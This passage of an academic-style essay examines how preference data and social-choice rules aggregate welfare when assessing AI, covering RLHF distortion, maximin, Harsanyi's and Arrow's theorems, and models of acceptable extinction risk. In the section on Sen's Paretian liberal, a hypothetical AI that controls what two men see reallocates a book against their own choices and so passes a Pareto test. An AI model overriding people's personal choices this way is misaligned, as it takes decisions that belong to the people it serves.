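| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25 |

The worst case gets worse as raters become more reliable, because people who always pick their favourite reveal nothing about how much they care.

The proof uses a small group with a strong preference. In its example, β = 5 and about 5 per cent of people get utility 1 from one special response and 0 from any other. The other 95 per cent get 0 from the special response and 0.02 from each of the rest. Raters split evenly on every pair of responses, so the data cannot show which response is special, even though its average utility is 0.048, about 2.5 times the 0.019 of each of the others.

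RLHF can do much worse when the penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. In one of Gölz and colleagues' examples, the model almost never gives most people's favourite response, so in practice it has to choose between a response that a tiny minority loves and one that most people find tolerable. Nearly all the comparisons in the data are with the favourite, and the minority's response beats it slightly more often than the tolerable one does. RLHF therefore chooses the minority's response, although its average utility is far lower. In such cases the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

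Nash learning from human feedback avoids this by working without scores. It looks for a model π whose responses do as well as possible against those of whichever rival model π′ is hardest to beat:

choose π to maximise the minimum over π′ of P(people prefer π's response to π′'s).

Such a model wins at least half of its comparisons against any permitted rival, including the one with the highest average utility. Write U for average utility, L = 1/4 and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. Gölz and colleagues show that the share of comparisons x wins against y exceeds one half by at most β(L·U(x) − ℓ·U(y)). Since the Nash model wins at least half against the best one,

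L·U(Nash) ≥ ℓ·U(best),

and L/ℓ equals D, the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee.

The Nash learning formula contains a maximum and a minimum, but it differs from the maximin test because its minimum is over rival models rather than people. If 60 per cent of people prefer A to everything else, Nash learning always gives A, even if the other 40 per cent hate it.

### Why two comparisons can reveal more than one

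To apply maximin, an assessor has to know who does badly, which one comparison per rater can't show. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a welfare of 2 with a response that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Total welfare is the same, but maximin favours the first. Half of the raters would choose each response, and would still do so if the two were swapped, so the data can't show which has the higher minimum.

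Asking each rater two questions can help distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. For example, half of one population might strongly prefer long answers and the other half short ones, while everyone in a second population is indifferent and picks at random. If each person answers one question, both populations split evenly. If each person answers two questions about different topics, everyone in the divided population chooses the same length twice, whereas half of the indifferent people choose one long answer and one short one. The developer has to know which answers came from the same person, but preference datasets usually don't keep this information.

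*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences across people, if researchers can ask about any combination of features. The paper describes each response by a list of features and each person by a list of weights, and a person's utility from a response is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that person's weight for it. One comparison can be enough if people also say whether their preference is strong, provided that everyone means the same thing by "strong".

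They estimate moments of the distribution, such as its average and its spread, instead of each person's weights. If researchers ask about randomly chosen directions q in the space of features, then

average weights = (1/c) × average over q of (share who prefer more of q) × q,

where c depends only on the number of features. The average weights determine each response's average utility, so a single comparison per person is enough for the total-welfare test. The spread requires two.

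This is consistent with the 60–40 example because Ge and colleagues also assume that everyone's weights have the same overall strength. Someone who cares little about one feature must then care more about another, and further questions can reveal this. Suppose A is friendlier than B but otherwise the same, and everyone's weights have an overall strength of 10. In the first group, the 60 people who slightly prefer A must care mainly about something else, say accuracy, while the other 40 care only about avoiding friendliness. If other raters from this group choose between a friendlier answer and a more accurate one, they all pick the more accurate one, whereas 60 per cent of raters from the second group pick the friendlier one.

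The assumption of equal strength is an interpersonal comparison, and the choices can't confirm it. Under this assumption, a person with mild feelings about everything counts as much as a person with intense ones. An assessor who rejects it again can't tell the two groups apart.

Even under these conditions, the worst-off person is still hard to find. Unlimited data would reveal every type of person, but a real sample of raters can easily miss a very small group.

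### Training for the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tried to build a version of maximin into training. They sorted raters into groups by their choices, fitted a reward model to each group, and repeatedly trained the language model to do better for whichever group had the lowest reward. They also proved that a single reward model must serve some groups badly, and that the problem gets worse as a group becomes smaller or its preferences more distinctive.

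In a test of this, GPT-4 played the raters. When two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70 per cent of the time. When the first group was ten times larger, its accuracy fell to 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in one set of tests.

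| Training | Win rate with group 1 | Win rate with group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Single reward, groups of equal size | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, group 1 ten times larger | 55.1% | 45.1% |

MaxMin-RLHF did much better for the second group and apparently no worse for the first. But the test used only 50 questions and no human raters, so it is weak evidence about real people.

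Identifying the worst-off group is also difficult with this method, because choices determine only the differences between a group's scores. Adding 10 to every score in one group's reward model doesn't change its predictions, but it can change which group has the lowest reward. The developer therefore has to set each group's zero point some other way.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that MaxMin-RLHF also performs poorly when the group with the lowest reward is a minority. Their version learns traits the groups' preferences share instead of fitting entirely separate reward models, and it improved win rates by up to 20 per cent.

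A more recent approach drops the assumption that everyone must get the same answer. A chatbot that knows something about its users could give A to people who prefer A and B to people who prefer B, which may avoid the conflict between them. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that guarantees the distortion limit D, apart from sampling error, for every group on a list at once. The groups can overlap, and each user makes only one comparison. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the model is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. The number of users required grows slowly with the number of groups but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. If that group makes up 1 per cent of users, the method needs about ten times as many users in total as it would if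 the group made up 10 per cent.

They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. It learned from one simulated choice per person, and they used other people's ratings to measure how satisfied each group would be. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. This means the group got about 93 per cent of what the best single mix of coffees would have given it, compared with 78 per cent under Nash learning. These losses are much smaller than the theoretical worst cases. But coffee is a simple product, and the ratings showed how much people liked each one, which ordinary preference data don't.

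This is still not maximin, because Brodkey and colleagues compare each group with the best it could have had from a single mix of responses. A group whose best option is poor can therefore count as well served.

### Views about fairness that pairs of responses miss

Raters may have egalitarian views of their own, and asking more questions of the same kind won't necessarily reveal them. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that priorities such as equal treatment apply to a system's decisions as a whole. A rater might want an AI that selects job applicants to choose fairly between two regions. When she compares one applicant from each region, her answer depends on whom the AI has chosen elsewhere, but she doesn't have that information. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single decisions can't reveal the strongest priorities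 of this kind at all.

Flanigan and Si suggest asking people directly about their priorities and using the answers to interpret their choices. They would also let people say they can't decide, because someone whose values conflict may otherwise answer arbitrarily. In their simulations, this considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn a person's preferences. Ge and colleagues solve a different problem, which is how to measure the spread of people's utilities from a given response.

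### Liking a response and being better off

The most serious limit of preference data for an assessor is that they have the wrong baseline. A rater compares one AI response with another, not life with the AI and life without it. If her welfare would be 10 without AI, 8 with response A and 6 with response B, she will choose A, and the developer will record a success. Adding or subtracting the same amount from her utility for every response would leave her choices unchanged, so even perfect data about her preferences between responses can't show whether the AI has made her better off.

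A developer could ask her to compare A with no answer, or with an answer from a human expert. This would show whether she wants to use the AI once it exists, but not whether she would be better off if nobody had it. Her choice also shows what she likes at the time, which may not be good for her, as in the Facebook experiment.

Most people affected by AI never rate its outputs. Halpern and colleagues note that a small group of evaluators provides the comparisons, and that reward models have to generalise from them to everyone else. If 95 per cent of people gain 1 unit of welfare each and the other 5 per cent, who never rate, lose 20 each, total welfare falls by 5 units for every 100 people, but the data include ratings only from people who gained.

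Developers increasingly use AI to predict the choices of people they haven't asked. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that these predictions are much less accurate for some people than for others, and developed a way to direct scarce human labels towards the people whom the AI predicts worst. In tests with invented user profiles, human labels for 20 per cent of the comparisons recovered 75 to 86 per cent of the accuracy lost by relying entirely on AI labels. This could make training data fairer to people whom developers seldom ask. But the paper's measure of a person's utility covers only how accurately the data represent her choices, so a system could predict perfectly which translation an unemployed translator would prefer and still contain no information about the job she lost.

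## Judging before the outcome is known

Suppose an AI health service would give each of the world's 8.2 billion people a benefit that they value as much as one extra day of life, but would also expose each of them to an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. If a person who dies loses 40 years of life, the risk shortens each person's life by about 21 minutes on average. Everyone's prospects therefore improve by nearly a day. But it is practically certain that some people would die, and the expected number is about 8,200. A trial on a million people would have a 37 per cent chance of including no deaths from the service, so the assessor might not know about the risk.

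The service is a Pareto improvement ex ante, meaning that it improves people's prospects before the outcome is known. It almost certainly isn't one ex post, when the assessor judges by what each person actually gets. The maximin and total-welfare tests also have both versions. For an ex ante test, the assessor averages each person's welfare over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and applies the test to those averages. For an ex post test, she applies it to each possible outcome and then weighs the results.

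For total welfare, the order makes no difference, because the expected total equals the sum of everyone's expected welfare:

E[x₁ + … + xₙ] = E[x₁] + … + E[xₙ].

The service adds about 22 million years' worth of benefit and takes away about 328,000 years of life, so it passes the total-welfare test whether we judge prospects or outcomes. For maximin, that choice can change the result. If everyone would have had the same welfare without the service, it raises the lowest prospect but lowers the lowest outcome to that of someone it kills.

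### Independent and shared risks

Now suppose the one-in-a-million risk comes from a hidden flaw that will kill either everyone or no one.

| | Independent risk | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of death | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths | 8,200 | 8,200 |
| Likely number of deaths | 8,000 to 8,400 | 0 |
| Probability that nobody dies | practically zero | 99.9999% |
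| Probability that everybody dies | practically zero | 1 in a million |

Each person's prospects are the same in both columns, so the two columns rank equally on the ex ante Pareto test. Expected total welfare is also equal if the assessor counts only people alive today. The shared risk does much better on the ex post Pareto test because it would almost certainly leave no losers.

This has some merit, because under a shared risk nobody dies so that others can benefit. But the shared risk could end humanity, and with it every later generation, whereas the world would recover from 8,200 deaths. Growiec and Prettner (2026) suggest in *The Economics of p(doom)* that people may accept a higher risk of their own death than humanity would accept of its extinction, because a population can replace individuals by having children. An assessor therefore needs to know whether the deaths would happen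 together, as well as each person's risk.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The ex ante Pareto principle seems modest, but in 1955 Harsanyi proved that it has a surprising consequence. His aggregation theorem concerns lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities. It has three premises:

- Each person ranks lotteries by their expected utility.
- The assessor also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some measure W of how good each outcome is for society.
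- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the assessor, and if everyone prefers one of them, so does she.

It follows that W must be a weighted sum of people's utilities, apart from a constant:

W = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

An example with two people shows why. Outcome X gives Ann 9 and Ben 1, Y gives Ann 1 and Ben 9, and Z gives each of them 5. A coin toss between X and Y gives each an expected utility of 5, so both are indifferent between the toss and Z. The assessor must then be indifferent too, by the third premise. The toss is worth the average of X and Y, by the second. If she is impartial and thinks X and Y equally good, the toss is worth the same as X, so Z is no better than X even though it divides utility equally. The same reasoning rules out maximin and any other rule that gives extra weight to people with low utility.

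The theorem doesn't require equal weights, so Weymark (2012) calls the result "weighted utilitarian" in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*. To justify equal weights, an assessor needs to be impartial and to measure everyone's utility on a common scale, which brings back the problem of comparing one person's gains with another's.

### Diamond's coin

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise. Suppose Ann and Ben both need a treatment, but there is only enough for one. The assessor can give it to Ann or toss a coin for it. Whoever gets the treatment has a utility of 1 and the other has 0, so the total is 1 in every case. If giving it to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Ben, the second premise implies that the toss is just as good as either. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Ben a fair chance.

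Maximin favors the toss only in its ex ante version, because the toss raises the lowest prospect from 0 to a half but still leaves one person with 0.

Critics of Diamond reply that his view would require the assessor to keep tossing coins forever. Once the coin has landed in Ann's favour, giving her the treatment is again unequal, so a second toss would seem fairer. As *Assessing risky social situations* explains, Epstein and Segal answered that the assessor can take the past into account. Ben has already had his chance, so the assessor doesn't need to toss again.

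Designers of automated systems that share out scarce resources have to decide whether fairness means equal expected outcomes or equal results, as Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Welfarist Control Design*. If a daily coin toss decides which of two households gets a limited supply of electricity, each household will probably get it on between 164 and 201 days in a year, so the results will be nearly equal too. When there is only a single decision about who gets a liver transplant, the system can give patients a fair chance but not equal results.

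### What the utility numbers measure

Sen also objected that the theorem might not support utilitarianism even if all its premises are true. The theorem's utilities come from people's choices between lotteries. If the best outcome scores 1 and the worst scores 0, an outcome scores 0.8 for a person who would be equally happy with that outcome or with a gamble that gives an 80 per cent chance of the best and a 20 per cent chance of the worst. This number describes her attitude to gambles and may not be proportional to how well her life goes.

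Suppose an assessor has a separate measure of welfare, and Ann and Ben are both cautious, so that each one's utility is the square root of their welfare. In one outcome, Ann has a welfare of 1 and Ben has 9. In the other, each has 4. Their utilities add up to 4 in both outcomes, so the two are equally good by Harsanyi's sum. But total welfare is 10 in the first and 8 in the second, so the total-welfare test favors the first. Here the theorem supports a rule that gives priority to the worse off rather than the total-welfare test.

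*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that the philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection". Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by denying that "well-being" already has a precise numerical meaning. If it has no such meaning, it makes little sense to ask whether the utilities match well-being. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, accepts that another reply, from Broome and Mathias Risse, identifies a feature of expected utility that he and Sen had ignored, but he finds the reply inadequate as a moral argument.

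Greaves's defence is plausible if the assessor has no other measure of welfare. It is less useful to an assessor who adds up life satisfaction scores or years of healthy life, because these measures have their own units. That assessor may have good reasons to add them up, but can't rely on Harsanyi's theorem unless people's choices between gambles fit the same scale.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

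Harsanyi's framework also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* states that his theorem applies only when probabilities are objective or agreed. People disagree widely about what AI will do, so a policy can look like a Pareto improvement when it isn't one.

Suppose Ann would love a world in which AI did most paid work, and Ben would hate it. Ann thinks that deploying a new system will probably lead to this world, and Ben thinks it probably won't.

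| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Their probability that AI replaces most paid work | 80% | 20% |
| Change in welfare if it does | +10 | −10 |
| Change in welfare if it doesn't | −10 | +10 |
| Expected change, by their own probabilities | +6 | +6 |

Ann and Ben both favour deployment, so it passes the ex ante Pareto test, but one of them will gain 10 and the other will lose 10. If the assessor uses a single probability p that Ann gains, her expected change is 20p − 10 and Ben's is 10 − 20p. These add up to zero, so they can't both be positive, whatever the value of p.

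In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) uses "spurious unanimity" to describe agreement that people reach for conflicting reasons. In his example, an international organisation offers to build a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. The rest want it because they treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Mongin argues that because the two groups' reasons conflict, their agreement gives the organisation no reason either to build the bridge or to refuse.

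He considers counting people's agreement only when they agree about both the probabilities and the value of the outcomes. This would exclude Ann and Ben's agreement. It would also avoid a problem for assessors who follow every unanimous preference. Under certain technical conditions, a theorem shows that if such an assessor also maximises expected utility, they have to adopt either one person's probabilities or one person's utilities, whatever everyone else thinks.

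But even an agreed probability can be wrong. Suppose 1 per cent of the balls in an urn are white and the rest black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An assessor asks each how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them. Someone who drew a white ball will answer 1 per cent, because the total is even only if the other person also drew white. If both say 1 per cent, the assessor can work out that both drew white balls, so the total is certainly even.

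The two people would have realised this themselves if they had shared what they knew. The same could happen if two AI laboratories each found a warning sign, assumed it was a fluke and kept it secret. An assessor should therefore give more weight to people's agreement if they have shared what they know.

### The case against judging by prospects

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue that the ex ante Pareto principle can go wrong even when everybody agrees on the probabilities. In their example, two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa treats them. She can make only one of two medicines and must give it to both children. The first leaves both with a considerable visual impairment. The second leaves one with perfect sight and the other with a severe impairment, and each child is equally likely to be the one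 with perfect sight.

| Medicine | Adam's utility | Bill's utility |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Second, if Adam is lucky | 1 | 0.65 |
| Second, if Bill is lucky | 0.65 | 1 |
| Second, expected | 0.825 | 0.825 |

The second medicine gives both children better prospects, so the ex ante Pareto principle favours it. But Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that Teresa cares about equality. If she knew which child would be the lucky one, she would choose the first medicine for the other's sake. She would do so whichever child it was, so they conclude that she should choose the first medicine now.

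In 2009 a US task force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged that, for each woman, the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits. But screening would have greatly helped women with undiagnosed cancer, who were among those who would end up worst off.

The argument won't persuade someone who cares only about the total, which is 1.65 with the second medicine and 1.6 with the first. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also note that it doesn't apply when everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated, as under a shared risk. It does apply to the health service with independent risks. Suppose an assessor would refuse to let 8,200 named people die to give everyone else the equivalent of an extra day. She would refuse whoever those people were, so she would have to refuse the service too.

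### The case for it

A defender can reply that this rules out far too much. Ambulances sometimes kill pedestrians, and vaccines occasionally kill patients. If a city knew which pedestrians its ambulances would kill next year, it would keep those ambulances off the road. But it doesn't know, and everyone is safer with ambulances than without them. The city can tell each resident that it made the best choice for her with the information it had. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve consider a similar justification and answer that someone who cares about people's real interests should ask what fully informed guardians would want.

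John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, gives qualified support to the ex ante view, which judges policies by what each person could accept beforehand. He discusses public health decisions in which helping the people most at risk conflicts with saving the most people. The ex ante view fits our intuitions in many of these cases, though perhaps not in all.

The principle may also need a better definition. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the usual one is incomplete, because a person's prospects can depend on how we describe her. With the second medicine, Adam has an even chance of perfect sight, but "the unlucky child" has no chance of it, even though that child may be Adam. The paper considers two ways to complete the definition and argues that one of them gives a coherent principle that is faithful to the original idea.

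The ex ante test seems most convincing when people face similar risks, share their information and benefit from the same policy that endangers them. It is less convincing when the assessor could easily find out who will be harmed, for example by screening users for a condition that makes a health chatbot dangerous. She could then make everyone's prospects look good by choosing not to check.

### How much risk of extinction is acceptable?

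Growiec and Prettner apply expected welfare to the largest shared risk. They model transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year. With one, it might grow by 30 per cent, but there is a probability p that everyone dies at once. If W₀ is welfare without a takeover and W_A is welfare with an AI that serves people well, an impartial planner accepts the gamble when

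(1 − p)W_A > W₀.

The answer depends mainly on θ, which determines how quickly extra consumption loses value, as η did for income in the earlier formula. The results below discount future welfare at 3 per cent a year.

| θ | Highest risk of immediate extinction the planner would accept |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

At θ = 0.7, welfare in the good outcome is infinite, so any chance of it outweighs everything else. When θ is above 1, the welfare people can get from consumption at any one time has a ceiling, so growth can add only a little to lives that are already good, while extinction would eliminate all their future welfare. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which most studies of individual behaviour support, and conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

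They also describe three welfare functions that an AI could maximise, based on total welfare, average welfare and the consumption of the worst-off person. If the population grows at a fixed rate whatever happens, switching from average to total welfare subtracts the growth rate from the discount rate. With population growth of 2 per cent a year, the discount rate would fall from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The acceptable risk would rise from 45 to 69 per cent at θ = 1, and fall from 0.28 to 0.22 per cent at θ = 1.5. These changes are small compared with the effect of θ.

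Growiec and Prettner leave inequality out of their figures and don't calculate results for the worst-off person. The planner could therefore approve a future in which average consumption rose sharply while millions of people became poorer. They acknowledge that many people could do badly even if an AI broadly shared human goals.

The very low figures also depend on how far consumption today exceeds the minimum people need to survive. The published results imply that it is already about 47,000 times that minimum, which puts people at more than 99 per cent of the welfare ceiling when θ is 1.5. If the ratio were 50, the same formula would allow a risk of about 9 per cent instead of 0.28 per cent. The model is therefore stronger evidence that the acceptable risk is sensitive to these assumptions than that any particular risk is acceptable.

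### Whose probabilities, and prospects or results

An assessor who judges AI in advance has to state whose probabilities she uses. Growiec and Prettner list estimates of the probability that AI will lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment, ranging from under 0.01 per cent to over 95 per cent. Using a developer's own estimate is risky because the developer profits from deployment. Growiec and Prettner add that the decision may rest with a few political leaders or company heads who are unusually willing to take risks on everyone's behalf.

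Letting each person use her own probabilities respects her judgement, but it allows the kind of agreement that Ann and Ben reached. The assessor can avoid this by using one set of probabilities for everybody. If she also gives the level of risk at which the verdict changes, less depends on which set she chooses. For example, the health service improves a person's prospects as long as her risk of death is below about 1 in 14,600, so a reader who distrusts the figure of one in a million can see how wrong it would have to be to change the verdict.

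She also has to state whether she is judging prospects or results, and whether the risks are independent or shared. For the health service with independent risks, she could report that it improves everyone's prospects and that it will kill about 8,200 people. Both statements are true, but a company that published only the first would lead most readers to think nobody would die.

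## Why no single rule meets every reasonable condition

The Pareto, maximin and total-welfare tests all have faults, and looking for a better rule won't always help. Economists and philosophers have taken several short lists of conditions that most people would accept, and proved for each list that no rule can meet every condition on it.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked how to combine people's rankings of some options into one ranking for society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists four conditions he set:

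- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for any coherent rankings that people might have.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single person's preferences always decide the result.

The result must also be an ordering, which means that it ranks every pair of options (allowing ties) and that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Arrow proved that no rule can meet all these conditions if there are at least three options.

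Majority voting fails because it can go round in a circle. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara rank three policies on powerful AI models:

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Free release | Licences | Ban |
| Ben | Licences | Ban | Free release |
| Cara | Ban | Free release | Licences |

Two of the three prefer free release to licences, two prefer licences to a ban, and two prefer a ban to free release. If a policy passes when a majority prefers it to the baseline, free release passes in a country that now requires licences and fails in one that has a ban. A government that adopted every change that passed could move from licences to free release, to a ban, and then back to licences.

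Other ways of counting the votes don't help. Suppose a rule meets Arrow's conditions and treats all people and all policies alike. Each pair of policies splits the three people two against one, so the rule must treat every pair the same way. If the side with two people wins, the result is the circle above, and if the side with one person wins, the circle runs backwards. Otherwise, every such split is a tie. But suppose everyone prefers free release to a ban, while Ann and Ben rank licences last and Cara ranks them first. Free release then ties with licences, and licences tie with a ban, so free release must tie with a ban even though everyone prefers free release. Arrow's proof also covers rules that favour some people or some policies.

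The Pareto criterion escapes the theorem because it leaves such pairs unranked instead of calling them ties. It meets all four conditions, but it isn't a complete ordering. The Borda count does produce a complete ordering, but it breaks independence, as in the earlier example of a reward model and a paraphrased response. (Reward models can even break weak Pareto.)

A third way out is to give up unrestricted domain. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting produces no circles if the options lie along a line and everybody likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, in either direction. So if there is a majority circle, at least one person's preferences don't have this shape, as Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. If the line runs from free release through licences to a ban, that person is Cara, because she ranks licences last. Perhaps she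 thinks they would hand the market to a few large companies. If she ranked free release last instead, licences would beat both other policies. But an assessor can't choose people's preferences, and disagreements about AI involve more than how strict the rules should be.

### What comparisons between people make possible

Arrow's theorem assumes that the rule uses only people's rankings, so the rule can't reflect whether Cara is worse off than Ann, or whether Ben would lose more than Ann would gain. Giving each person a welfare score on a separate scale doesn't solve the problem. Hall and colleagues report that if nobody can compare these scales, the only rules that meet weak Pareto, independence and continuity are still dictatorships. Continuity means that a tiny change in someone's welfare can't change a clear verdict.

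One way to partly avoid this problem is to compare the two options using a fixed benchmark. Each person's score is their gain over the benchmark, and the rule multiplies the gains together. For two people, gains of 3 and 3 (a product of 9) beat gains of 1 and 8 (a product of 8). Changing the units of one person's scale multiplies every product by the same number, so it can't change the ranking. This rule, which comes from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining, requires every outcome to be better than the benchmark for everyone, because two losses of 3 would also give a product of 9. An assessor therefore can't use the world without AI as the benchmark if some people may be worse off with AI.

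In 1970 Sen showed that interpersonal comparisons make other rules possible. Which rules become possible depends on the kind of comparison, as the earlier table shows. Suppose the assessor can compare only welfare levels. Hall and colleagues report that if everyone counts equally and the other conditions hold, including continuity, she has to judge an outcome by the welfare of the person in some fixed position, such as the worst off, the median or the best off. They then add a fairness condition. Moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off person must never count as making things worse if it affects nobody else and doesn't reverse the two people's order. Only judging by the worst-off person meets this condition, and that rule is maximin.

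The economist Peter Hammond in 1976, and Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers in 1977, derived leximin in a similar way. They required the rule to rank any change that helps someone and harms nobody as an improvement, which maximin doesn't always do. But leximin violates continuity. It ranks (2, 10) above (2, 3), but if the lowest level in the second list rises to 2.001, it ranks (2.001, 3) above (2, 10). A tiny measurement error can therefore reverse the ranking even when the second person has 7 units at stake.

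If the assessor can compare gains and losses between people but not levels of welfare, the conditions lead to a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, or to total welfare if everyone counts equally. Harsanyi derived the weighted sum differently, from conditions on choices under risk.

These theorems show which rule suits an assessor who can make only one kind of comparison, not whether maximin or total welfare is better. An assessor who can make both kinds has more rules to choose from. For example, she can score an outcome by a mixture of its average and its minimum, (1 − γ) × average + γ × minimum, where γ is between 0 and 1. In the five-person example, S (average 8.6, minimum 1) scores higher than M (average 5.8, minimum 4) only if γ is below about 0.48. She can't work out which γ to use by getting better information about welfare.

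### Unanimity and personal choice

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) shows a conflict between weak Pareto and personal freedom. Sen thought people should decide some matters for themselves, such as the colour of their walls and whether they sleep on their back, even if most people would like them to choose differently. His formal condition requires only that at least two people can each decide between at least one pair of options. No rule can meet both this condition and weak Pareto for all possible preferences without sometimes ranking options in a cycle, such as A above B, B above C and C above A.

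In Sen's example, a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* can be read by Prude, by Lewd, or by nobody. According to an explanation quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd do so. Lewd would enjoy the book, but would enjoy corrupting Prude even more.

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
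| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

If Prude may decide what he reads, society must prefer nobody reading the book to Prude reading it. If Lewd may decide what he reads, society must prefer Lewd reading it to nobody reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so weak Pareto requires society to prefer this too, and the three preferences form a cycle.

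If each man decides for himself, Lewd reads the book. Suppose instead that an AI system controlling what both men see takes the book from Lewd and gives it to Prude. Both men prefer this outcome, so it is a Pareto improvement, even though Lewd wants to read the book and Prude doesn't. An AI system can therefore pass the Pareto test by making people's personal choices for them.

The assessor could avoid this conflict by ignoring preferences about how other people live, which Gabriel also thought suspect. Prude is then better off without the book and Lewd is better off with it. But she would have to decide which preferences to ignore, and a parent's hopes for a child are also preferences about someone else's life. Alternatively, the men could agree that Prude will read the book. Nobody would then have overridden their choices, but someone would have to make sure that he reads it.

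Another possibility is to restrict which preferences the rule has to handle. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom leads to a version of the same conflict, and that restricting preferences is not an easy way to avoid it.

### When people value goods differently

Most people who care about inequality would approve of a transfer from a rich person to a poor one if the rich person remained at least as rich as the poor one. Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, show that approving of such transfers can conflict with the Pareto principle when there are several goods and people have different tastes.

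In the bread-and-fish example, Ann prefers bread and Ben prefers fish. A basket of the food each prefers adds 2 to that person's welfare, and a basket of the other food adds 1.

| State | Ann has | Ben has | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 bread, 1 fish | 10 bread, 6 fish | 19 | 22 |
| 2 | 9 bread, 3 fish | 10 bread, 4 fish | 21 | 18 |
| 3 | 6 bread, 10 fish | 1 bread, 9 fish | 22 | 19 |
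| 4 | 4 bread, 10 fish | 3 bread, 9 fish | 18 | 21 |

Two people can end up back where they started even if every step is either a Pareto improvement or a transfer from rich to poor. In state 1, Ben has more bread and more fish than Ann. He gives her two baskets of fish, which leads to state 2, where he still has more of both. A new technology then produces less bread and more fish, and both people are better off in state 3. Ann now has more of both goods, so she gives Ben two baskets of bread, which leads to state 4. But both would be better off in state 1, so they give up the technology and return to it.

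Fleurbaey and Trannoy prove that if the total amounts of the goods can vary, as they do here, this conflict can arise whenever at least two people have different preferences. If the totals are fixed, it can arise only with three or more people. Giving the Pareto principle priority doesn't remove the conflict. In both transfers one person gains and the other loses, so the Pareto principle doesn't rank the two states and the transfer principle still determines the ranking. Allowing an incomplete ranking doesn't remove the conflict either, because the circle uses only comparisons that one of the two principles requires.

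The conflict doesn't arise when income is the only good, because the person with more income is then also better off. Bosmans, Lauwers and Ooghe (2006) explain in *A consistent multidimensional Pigou-Dalton transfer principle* that the relationship between what people have and how well off they are is more complex with several goods. Ben loses 4 when he gives up his fish, while Ann gains only 2. An assessor who uses a single measure of welfare would notice this net loss, but one who separately checks whether AI has made income, health and free time more equal might miss it and could recommend changes that leave everyone worse off.

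Fleurbaey and Trannoy suggest a ranking that keeps the Pareto principle. They fix a reference mix of goods, such as equal amounts of bread and fish, and consider dividing a total amount of it among people efficiently, with no one getting less of every good than someone else. The value of a state is the largest total that could be divided this way without making anyone better off than they are in that state. The drawback is that someone has to choose the mix. Fleurbaey and Trannoy also accept that assessors may sometimes have good reason to ignore preferences, for example when poor people are willing to sell a kidney.

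### Populations of different sizes

When the number of people can change, the total-welfare rule leads to the repugnant conclusion. In Parfit's formulation, for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, there is some much larger population whose existence would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. For example, ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of 1,000 billion. Two trillion people with a welfare of 1 each have a total of 2,000 billion, so the rule prefers the larger population.

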